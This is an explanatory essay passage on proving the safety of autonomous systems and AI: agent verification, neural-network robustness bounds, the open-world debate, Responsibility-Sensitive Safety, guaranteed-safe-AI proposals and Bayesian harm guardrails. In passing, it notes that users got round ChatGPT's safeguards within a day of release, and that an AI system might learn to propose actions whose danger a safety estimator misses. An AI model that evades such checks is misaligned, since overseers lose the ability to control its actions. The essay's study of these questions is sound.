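1. Engineers describe the agent and the information it can receive. In this case, the sensors report either that they have detected a survivor or that they haven't.
2. They check the agent in an *unrestricted environment*, where any of these reports may arrive, in any combination. Here they proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.
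3. They add facts or assumptions about the world. If the sensors always detect a survivor and the motors work, it follows that the robot will find the person or the area really is empty.

If the engineers change the agent, they have to revise the first step and check it again. If they learn something new about the environment, they only have to revise the third.

For safety, the central requirement is

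B(*p* ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬I*p*

B means the agent believes something, I means it intends something, and ◊ means "at some time in the future". So if the agent believes that achieving *p* will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend *p*.

Such checks find real mistakes. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that the agent in a satellite program would always return to its path after a disturbance. The proof failed, and they found that a badly timed message could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. They also checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft against a few of the UK's Rules of the Air. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on, while another requires left turns near an aerodrome. These would conflict if both applied, but the formal version of the second rule covers only turns made for navigation.

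### An obstacle the agent doesn't see

Suppose a car's agent receives one report, "obstacle ahead" or "no obstacle ahead", and brakes if it believes there is an obstacle. The model checker tries both reports and finds that the agent never intends to drive into something it believes is there. Then a mattress falls off a lorry and the sensors miss it. The agent receives "no obstacle ahead", continues and hits the mattress. The checker had already passed this run because the requirement, like the pedestrian rule in the Tempe example, concerns only what the agent believes.

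Fisher and colleagues accept this, arguing that nobody can model the real world precisely and that we judge people in a similar way, by whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had. Regulators who certify an aircraft usually assume that the pilot means to keep it safe, whereas engineers can check an agent's intentions. After a crash, investigators would also know from the proof to look for a false belief rather than a reckless decision.

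The comparison with people is limited, because we also expect a driver to be able to see. An agent that never believed anything was dangerous would satisfy the formula. Fisher and colleagues' method doesn't analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and they recognise that somebody must do this separately.

The word "unrestricted" can also mislead. The checker covers every combination of reports the agent can receive, but Horvitz's open world contains things that no report describes. If the agent receives reports only about vehicles, pedestrians and red lights, it may well receive the same reports for a road with a fallen power line as for a clear road.

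This approach also needs explicit beliefs and plans to check. An agent built on a language model works in ordinary language, and its outputs vary by chance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to such agents. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and confining neural networks to tasks such as recognising images, where rules work badly. In a car designed that way, the agent's beliefs about the road come from a neural network.

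### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple units. In a common type, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers can write down the whole calculation exactly, but they can't tell from the weights why the network labels an image as it does.

Researchers most often try to prove that a neural network is *locally robust*. A network is locally robust at an input *x*₀, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to every input whose components each lie within ε of the corresponding component of *x*₀. For an image, changing the brightness of each pixel by up to ε cannot change the label. This property matters because researchers have found many networks that change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice.

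A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs and two units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

Its score is *s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.25, and it reports a pedestrian when *s* is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4), *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0.2, so *s* is 0.55 and it reports a pedestrian.

With a radius of 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then *h*₁ is at least 0.8 and *h*₂ is at most 0.4, so *s* is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. This proves that the label can't change. The method, called *interval bound propagation*, is fast because it only computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit.

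With a radius of 0.2, the same method gives *h*₁ ≥ 0.6 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.6, so it can show only that *s* is at least −0.25, which leaves the question open. The bound is too cautious because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which occurs when *x*₁ is 0.4, with the largest *h*₂, which occurs when *x*₁ is 0.8, and *x*₁ can't have both values.

A solver can determine whether the network is robust at this radius by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the score simplifies to 2*x*₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.15. If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero and the score is above 0.55. The network is therefore robust. However, each unit that might or might not be zero can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

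*Linear bound propagation* bounds each uncertain unit above and below by linear functions of the inputs. At radius 0.2, *h*₂ is at most 0.75(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.15. Substituting this into the score gives *s* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.05, enough for a proof without splitting into cases.

| Radius | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from straight lines | True lowest score |
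|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

At radius 0.3 the network really isn't robust. The input (0.6, 0.1) gives a score of −0.05, and the pedestrian disappears.

One early test of solvers on a realistic problem used ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, to replace the system's large table of scores. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a solver called Reluplex. They proved that 42 of the networks never give the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching within stated ranges of speed and angle. They also found an input that made one network break a different requirement, about when it may change its previous advice.

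Newer tools split the problem into cases and use linear bounds to discard most of them early. Developers compare tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where every tool gets the same networks and properties and has limited time. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2024. The results measure how many of the given properties a tool can prove or disprove, but not whether a driver would care about those properties.

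### Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian

Katz and colleagues could state useful requirements for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed. "Directly ahead and approaching" can easily be written as ranges of these quantities. No one knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in the road" as conditions on the pixel values of a camera image.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, raise this problem for a module that distinguishes people from other objects. To prove that the module recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain one. It would have to cover people in wheelchairs, people carrying ladders and people half hidden behind a van. If engineers had such a formula, the car could use it in place of the module.

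Local robustness doesn't fill this gap. It only requires the network to give the same answer for similar images, so a network that labels everything "road" is perfectly robust. Engineers can add photographs that people have labelled, and prove that the network gives the right answer for each photograph and its close neighbours. But the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits, and the labelled neighbourhoods cover almost none of these images. An image of a pedestrian in an unusual pose may be far from every labelled photograph.

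Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. Engineers can fairly easily require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object, without referring to the neural network. They can then work out what the network has to get right for the car to meet this requirement, or infer a rough specification for the network from examples.

A rule about keeping clear of any object helps with some errors. The Uber software in Tempe kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, and such a rule would not have depended on choosing the right class. The rule also avoids the need to define a pedestrian. But a proof about the whole car still needs a model of how objects in the road produce camera images and how the network turns those images into positions. We lack a description of what the sensors and network will do when a pedestrian is there.

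Ignoring classes also has a drawback. If the car is not allowed to distinguish a person from a parked van or a lamp post, its designers have to assume that any of them might move into its path. Seshia and colleagues warn that such broad assumptions produce too many false alarms to be useful. On a narrow street with cars parked along both sides, a car designed this way could hardly move.

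## Can safety in an open world be proved?

Every proof described so far depends on somebody's description of the surroundings, such as a braking rate or a list of possible reports. One argument concludes that no proof can do without such a description, and that nobody can therefore prove a system safe in an open world:

1. A proof covers a system together with a model of its surroundings.
2. No model of an open world contains everything relevant.
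3. In practice, then, the guarantee holds only if the system can tell when its model has failed.
4. Nobody can guarantee a detector that does this.

Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, argued that engineers could build a driverless car with provable guarantees. Tom Dietterich, who wrote *Rise of Concerns about AI* with Horvitz, replied online that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim accepted that as a general claim but thought a narrower claim about cars still held.

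### What a proof compares

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officials assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) thought that proving the station's program correct would not have prevented the alarm. Engineers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and a proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but Smith knew of none for how the model relates to the world. He wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

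Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which make physical machines do things. He wrote that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that had published his paper, that an absolute guarantee had never been their aim. The two positions are closer than the letter's tone suggests. seL4's developers, for example, publish the assumptions their proof makes about hardware, which is roughly where Fetzer located the gap between proof and performance.

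Smith's complaint about the size of verified programs is out of date. In 1985, verification reached programs of a few hundred lines, while seL4 has about 10,000 lines of verified code. But a proof of that size still can't show whether a radar echo is a missile. Manheim doesn't dispute this part of the argument. He writes that nobody is going to verify Newtonian physics, only that the car won't crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct.

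### Why models leave things out

The *qualification problem* is the impossibility of listing every precondition for an ordinary action. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions a designer adds, somebody can think of another.

The *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. In ordinary logic, "the robot paints the block" doesn't imply that the block stays where it is, so the designer has to add a statement saying so. With 20 actions and 50 properties, a designer might need nearly 1,000 such statements.

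McCarthy's remedy was *circumscription*, a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that things are normal unless its information implies otherwise. It concludes that the boat will get across, and withdraws that conclusion if it is told that an oar is missing. In effect, the program makes the closed-world assumption about everything that could go wrong. This is a sensible way to plan a crossing but a poor basis for a guarantee, because one new fact can overturn the conclusion, which never happens with an ordinary proof from true premises.

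Smith argues that models must leave things out to be useful. His example is a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a machine that fires projectiles when somebody opens the door. A working refrigerator would fail them if its owner put a running toaster inside. People who sign such contracts rely on common sense to cover what the terms leave out.

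Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons why an autonomous system will always meet events its designers didn't predict:

- People will invent new things after the system is in use.
- Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money.
- Customers will use the system in places the developers don't know.
- The possible combinations of events are too numerous to analyse.
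- Attackers look for whatever the developers failed to prepare for.

More money would help with the second and third objections, but no amount would let a designer model a vehicle that won't be invented for another ten years. The fourth is a stronger objection to testing than to proof, because the car's invariant covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions in existing proofs about machines that move. Each has already appeared in an example:

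| What the designer must know | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The state of the world in symbols, such as the distance to each obstacle | The camera misses a mattress |
| Everything that other agents might do | The other aircraft turns, though the proof assumed a straight course |
| How actions change position and speed | The car brakes at 2 m/s² on ice, though its software assumes 5 |

The model of other agents can allow them many choices, but it has to include every choice they might make.

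One response is to give up on models and rely on driving records. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate how much driving that would take. Human driving in the US causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. A car that averaged one fatal accident in a billion hours would still have about a 37% chance of finishing the test without any. The company would also have to repeat the test after changing the planning software. Fulton and colleagues reject a purely statistical case for the same reasons.

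### Allowing for anything physics permits

A more direct reply to the problem of missing objects is for the designer to assume only that whatever is on the road obeys physical limits. If no object can move faster than some speed, the car can keep clear even of things that nobody has invented yet, so the designer does not need a complete list of obstacles.

If people can sprint at 8 m/s and may set off in any direction without warning, someone standing two metres from a car's path could be in the way within a quarter of a second. A car that makes a decision every half second might not have begun to brake by then. To be certain of having stopped before anyone reached it, the car could not drive past an occupied pavement at any speed.

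Seshia and colleagues note that such broad models work well for verifying device drivers, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings is clear. In traffic, these models raise too many false alarms.

Standing still doesn't give complete safety either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it later. In their example, a car is surrounded by others on a busy road. Whatever it does, another car can drive into it, so none of its actions is absolutely safe.

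The physical limits are also part of a model. A limit on how fast things move doesn't cover a bridge that has lost its deck, and physics allows a road to have almost no grip.

### Proving that the car is not to blame

Manheim argues that even if nobody can prove that a car will never be in an accident, we may be able to prove that it will never cause one. He points out that we call a person a safe driver even though another car could still hit them.

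He relies on *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. It turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists its five principles:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
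3. Don't force your way through, even with right of way.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For each traffic scenario, engineers write a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, and a *proper response* that keeps the car safe if it begins the response while the condition holds. The proof assumes that other drivers follow the principles. Engineers also have to show that the car follows them, so that others can assume the same of it.

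The simplest scenario has one car following another in a single lane. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, after which it brakes at a comfortable rate *b*. The front car can brake at up to *B*. The gap must exceed

*v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

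or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop. The last subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Hasuo quotes values of ρ = 0.3 s, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car needs 59.1 m to stop and the front car at least 25 m, so the gap must exceed 34.1 m. A rule that allowed for the front car stopping instantly would require a gap of 59.1 m.

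Hasuo acknowledges that the rule leaves out physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the front car, on the ground that nobody would blame the rear car for the resulting collision. But a more common event, the front car hitting a stationary lorry, would also stop it in much less than 25 m. A rear car braking at its comfortable rate would then hit the wreck at about 14 m/s. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop with a metre and a half to spare, but the theorem doesn't require it to be able to brake that hard.

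Other proofs about traffic had already used blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachable-set calculations that exclude any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be responsible. The paper claims that rules of this kind can guarantee that a car won't cause a collision in the next one or two seconds.

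### How much the narrower claim covers

Manheim's plan has three layers. A verified kernel runs the software, simple checked code stops the neural network from breaking the RSS rules, and engineers measure how often the sensors fail. Dietterich recognised this as standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards and for parts such as brakes, whose failure rates engineers can estimate. He thought perception was much harder to treat this way.

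Another commenter, Oliver, objected that RSS's proofs apply only to a toy world, since a real road might be slippery or the software might misread its layout. Manheim had written that cars following the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, and he changed "have" to "cause". He also pointed out that RSS does cover pedestrians. According to the passages he quotes, a car must be able to stop at least 50 cm from a pedestrian on a residential street, and it must brake for a pedestrian who has entered the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian doesn't have right of way.

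The Tempe crash tests these rules. At 45 mph, a car covers about 110 m in 5.6 seconds, nearly twice the distance it needs for a full stop under the RSS values above. Elaine Herzberg was crossing where signs prohibited it, but the car would still have been at fault under the rule about braking for pedestrians, so RSS does not always excuse the machine. The rule would not have saved her, however, because Uber's software never recognised a pedestrian, and RSS does not prevent errors in perception.

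The rules are also less precise in the unforeseen situations where they matter most. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which translates the rules into a logic of obligations, leaves out those about limited visibility and avoidable crashes as too vague to formalise. Manheim says that the rule about avoidable crashes is the most challenging, but that the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally need it. This makes the proof easier, but a car could meet the guarantee and still have a crash that it could have avoided.

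Cause is hard to define. One commenter asked who is responsible when a car skids on oil from an overturned lorry, or on ice that the city could have salted. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car helps somebody by departing from the proper response. One example might be a driver who, to avoid hitting a child, brakes harder than the rules assume.

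The narrower claim is still useful. Rear-end collisions are common, and a car that provably keeps its distance would avoid causing many of them. But proving that the car won't be at fault doesn't prove that people won't get hurt, so the claim gives a manufacturer worried about liability more reason to be satisfied than it gives a pedestrian.

### Noticing that the model has failed

A theorem of the form "if φ, then ψ" guarantees ψ on the road only when φ is true there. A car may stay safe when φ is false, because designers usually assume more than they need. But nobody can count on this without another proof, which will have its own assumptions.

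Unless designers can make φ true by changing the surroundings, as Tempe did with its brick path, the system has to detect when φ has failed. Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers look for assumptions that are enough to guarantee safety and that the system can check efficiently as it runs. They report that this is feasible in simple cases. These checks use sensor readings, so they work only if the readings are correct and show the failure early enough for the system to act. The car on ice, for example, could not detect how its brakes would perform until it used them.

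In his reply, Dietterich concentrates on whether such detection can be guaranteed. He considers uncertainty from chance in familiar conditions a solved problem. To handle epistemic uncertainty, the system has to recognise that something is new, which it can do only if its internal representation separates new things from familiar ones. He believes nobody can guarantee this separation.

Suppose a fallen power line and a clear road produce the same internal representation. Any detector that works from that representation must give the same answer for both, so it either misses the power line or raises a false alarm on the clear road. Another sensor might distinguish the two, but engineers can't check every such pair, because some may include things they have never thought of.

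The premise that no detector can be guaranteed to catch every failure can hold only if the detector must also let the car drive, since one that always raises the alarm never misses anything. Dietterich offers this as a belief rather than a theorem, and experiments are needed to measure how well real detectors perform. He suggests training on the widest possible range of images, so that the representation captures at least all the *known* variation. He also points out that even when perception works, a car may be unable to predict where a toddler, a kangaroo or a new kind of scooter will go next.

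With that qualification, the argument against unconditional proof is convincing. A car can still be very safe in the open world even if nobody can prove it, and a conditional proof can still be useful.

### Naming the assumptions

Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. Manheim liked the idea and changed the title of his post.

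Some progress does fit this measure. seL4's developers removed their assumption about the compiler, and later proofs for ACAS X allow the other aircraft to manoeuvre. In both cases, the new theorem covers everything the old one did and more.

Often, though, researchers exchange one assumption for another. Fulton and colleagues built a learning program called FOSSIL that plays the video game *Road Runner*. It finds the car and the coyote on the screen by matching them against stored pictures, then permits only moves that satisfy a safety formula. FOSSIL no longer has to be given the positions in advance, but it does need a picture of every dangerous object and a matching method that works. Fulton and colleagues say they haven't shown how to make the matching robust. No obvious scale exists for comparing the old assumption with the new one, although some researchers try to put numerical bounds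 on how wrong a model can be.

A list of assumptions can't name something nobody has thought of, but a general assumption can still cover it. Smith concluded that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem at Thule, since nobody would have thought to mention the moon. He may have been too pessimistic. To prove that the station reported only real attacks, somebody would have had to write down a general assumption, such as "only missiles return echoes like these". An astronomer who read that might well have objected, even though it doesn't mention the moon. Smith says that attempting a proof forces people to make their model explicit and often uncovers mistakes. But a mistake like this one would be uncovered only if somebody with the right knowledge read the list.

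### Safety after deployment

Dietterich ended his reply by recommending *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. As he summarises it, an organisation has to maintain safety for as long as the system is in use, by looking for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A proof that the software meets its requirements would not reveal that the requirements are unsafe.

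Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded lanes and construction zones are examples of this kind of maintenance. A proof would not have needed to cover all these cases in advance, as long as someone noticed and corrected each one before it caused serious harm.

Maintenance can fail too. Dietterich says the biggest threat to it is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisation responsible, and that Leveson documents complex systems drifting towards greater risk as a result. The list of assumptions that includes the braking rate should therefore also include assumptions such as "engineers will investigate every near miss", which may be the first to become false.

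Manheim agreed that all this matters but objected to making it a condition of proving anything. He argued that code without known technical flaws is worth having even if a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. He is right that the two jobs can proceed separately, but they can also help each other. Each correction changes the software, and a proof that covers every controller within a safe range can still hold after a change that would make billions of test miles out of date.

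Learning from incidents protects the second person to meet a new danger, but it protects the first only if a near miss came earlier. Better management can't remove this limit. Marron and colleagues therefore want systems to respond well the first time, and they suggest general rules such as slowing down when the system can't understand what is happening. Drivers in Japan did something similar in 2011 when they saw the tsunami coming and turned round. Such a rule needs no model of tsunamis, but the system still has to recognise that it doesn't understand the situation.

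## Guarantees that hold relative to a world model

If engineers can't be sure an assumption is true, they may still be able to estimate how likely it is to be false and allow for that in the guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of powerful AI systems to do this. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if its developers can give a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. For example, the developers of an electricity-grid controller might show that it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year.

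Proponents of guarantees that hold relative to a world model argue that testing alone isn't enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

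### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee has three parts. The *world model* is an environment model that also covers how the system's outputs affect the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. If the verifier can check what the AI system proposes to do, nobody has to understand how the system works internally.

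Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Machine-learned causal models that people test against scientific ones (2), or causal models that experts audit in full (3) | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
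| Specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges (1), or ordinary language that an AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with some terms defined by neural networks (4), or parts that an AI writes and people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0), or tests of increasing thoroughness (1–5) | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever (6–7), or one that also measures how much it has left to cover (8) | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

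They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Many systems may be unable to reach the top levels. A sorting program can meet level 5 for the world model, because its specification can hold for every possible input. A car can't meet that level, because in some possible worlds a lorry hits the car whatever it does.

Developers can also mix levels, using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and proving safety for all of them, which is how the later ACAS X proofs treat the other aircraft. If the set is too broad, the system may have nothing useful it can do, as with cars in traffic.

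### Applying this to general-purpose AI

Engineers can write down at least some of the specification for a car. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need to specify what makes advice harmful, but that depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a simpler measure, such as how often users complain, but a chatbot that optimises that measure may score well while still doing harm. They could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, which resembles Fisher and colleagues' rule for rational agents, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a large neural network.

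Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a way round this. His paper is the original plan for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds research. In his plan, customers would not use the general-purpose AI directly. Developers would use it to build a *gatekeeper* for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid:

1. The AI helps human experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, which the experts audit.
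2. Developers train a controller for the grid in a form that is easier to verify.
3. The AI searches for a proof that the controller's probability of causing harm stays below a limit, and a small, verified program checks the proof.

The controller may then operate only within the limits of that proof. This makes the specification much easier to write, because it only has to define harm for an electricity grid. It also gives up much of what makes a general-purpose system useful, because each application needs a new model and specification.

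### How errors in the model limit the guarantee

Call a world model *right* if it doesn't understate the probability that this system will cause harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and the engineers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong. The bound on the overall chance of harm is 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. Improving the proof's figure to one in a billion would leave this bound at about one in a thousand, while reducing the chance of a wrong model to one in ten thousand would lower it to about one in ten thousand.

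A computer can check the one-in-a-million figure, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is usually somebody's judgement.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every model error leads to harm. If only one error in a hundred did, the total would be about eleven in a million. But to use that figure, engineers would need evidence about what happens when their model is wrong.

The guarantee also weakens with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model will stay safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes two decisions a second, with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 99.3% over an hour's drive (7,200 decisions) but less than 0.1% over 1,000 hours. The car may well stay safe for much longer, but the guarantee no longer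 gives any reason to expect it. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

### A bound that doesn't require knowing the true model

The calculation above relies on one model and a guess about whether it is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from many hypotheses about the world and use the most cautious of those that remain plausible. They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee refuses any action that any member considers too dangerous, it can't accept an action that the member with the correct theory would reject.

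Real hypotheses aren't equally plausible, so each has a weight, which is its probability given the data so far. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to its initial probability, or *prior*, multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. Suppose a car has stopped at a flooded lane, and its software gives these weights to four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm if the car drives on |
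|---|---|---|
| The water is shallow | 90% | 0.1% |
| The water is deep enough to stall the car | 8% | 1% |
| The water hides a hole in the road | 1.5% | 60% |
| The water hides a live cable | 0.5% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 1.5%. If the designers allow any action with less than a 5% chance of harm, a car that uses the average will drive on.

Bengio and colleagues count a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis with more weight. With α at 1%, the hypothesis about the hole is plausible and the one about the cable isn't. The highest chance of harm under any plausible hypothesis is 60%, so the car stays where it is.

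Their main result is that, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

P(harm under the true hypothesis) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any plausible hypothesis.

The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that this weight ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is greater than α. Since all the weights add up to 1, the true hypothesis then counts as plausible throughout, and the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the true one.

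A simpler version of the bound doesn't need α, but it assumes that each observation is an independent sample from a fixed distribution. An agent whose actions affect what it sees next doesn't meet that assumption. The simpler version also holds only once there is enough data, and the bound doesn't specify how much.

### What the caution costs

In the flooded lane example, α was 1%. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%, so the result covers only hypotheses with a prior above 20%. If the live-cable hypothesis had a prior of 2%, α would have to be below 0.1% for the result to cover it. The cable would then count as plausible, and the estimated chance of harm would rise to 90%. To protect against dangers that seemed unlikely at the start, the car has to guard against many more unlikely dangers, most of which aren't there.

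Bengio and colleagues measured this downside in a simple game. A program repeatedly chooses among ten options with known features. One of 1,024 equally likely rules determines how much reward each option tends to give, and the program has to infer the rule from the rewards it receives. If a reward is too high, an explosion ends the game. The explosion represents cases where seeking reward conflicts with safety. A *guardrail* blocks any option whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a set limit.

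The experiment covered 10,000 games of up to 25 choices for each setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few options and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guarantee does not apply when α exceeds 1/1,024, because each rule's prior is only 1/1,024.

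The limit on each choice also has to be much lower than the risk people would accept for the whole game. Even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%. This is because 25 choices that each carry a 10% risk together give a 93% chance of an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list needless refusals as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce them. They also don't know how to calculate the weights efficiently for realistic hypotheses, or how to correct for errors if a neural network estimates them. An AI system might also learn to propose actions whose danger the estimator fails to detect.

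The most important assumption is that the truth is among the hypotheses. If every hypothesis in the Uber car's software had confined pedestrians to crosswalks, choosing the most cautious one would not have helped. Designers can make it more likely that the truth is included by adding hypotheses. But the priors have to add up to 1, so each hypothesis then tends to get a smaller prior. As a result, α has to be smaller and the system refuses more often. Bengio and colleagues hope that later work can use partial explanations, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the world correctly and completely.

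### Objections to modelling bodies and societies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon build world models good enough to give strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

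He thinks biology is much harder still. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate the body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Scientists would also need measurements to start from. By 2024, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

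Modelling the effects of a chatbot may be even harder. A user might post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers wouldn't know whose minds to model. An accurate answer could also mislead people if somebody presents it out of context, as a genuine photograph can.

A reader who replied to Dickson objected that nobody had proposed to simulate whole bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues describe DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which only requires a machine to refuse a list of known sequences. The objection is fair for that example, but the same paper also proposes a system that would estimate the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection applies to that system. A list is much easier to verify, but it doesn't protect against pathogens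 that aren't on it.

Dickson also claims that supporters of the approach mostly expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is less demanding, since it accepts a bound on the probability of harm, and even an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time. They make three replies to the general complaint that the world is too complex to model:

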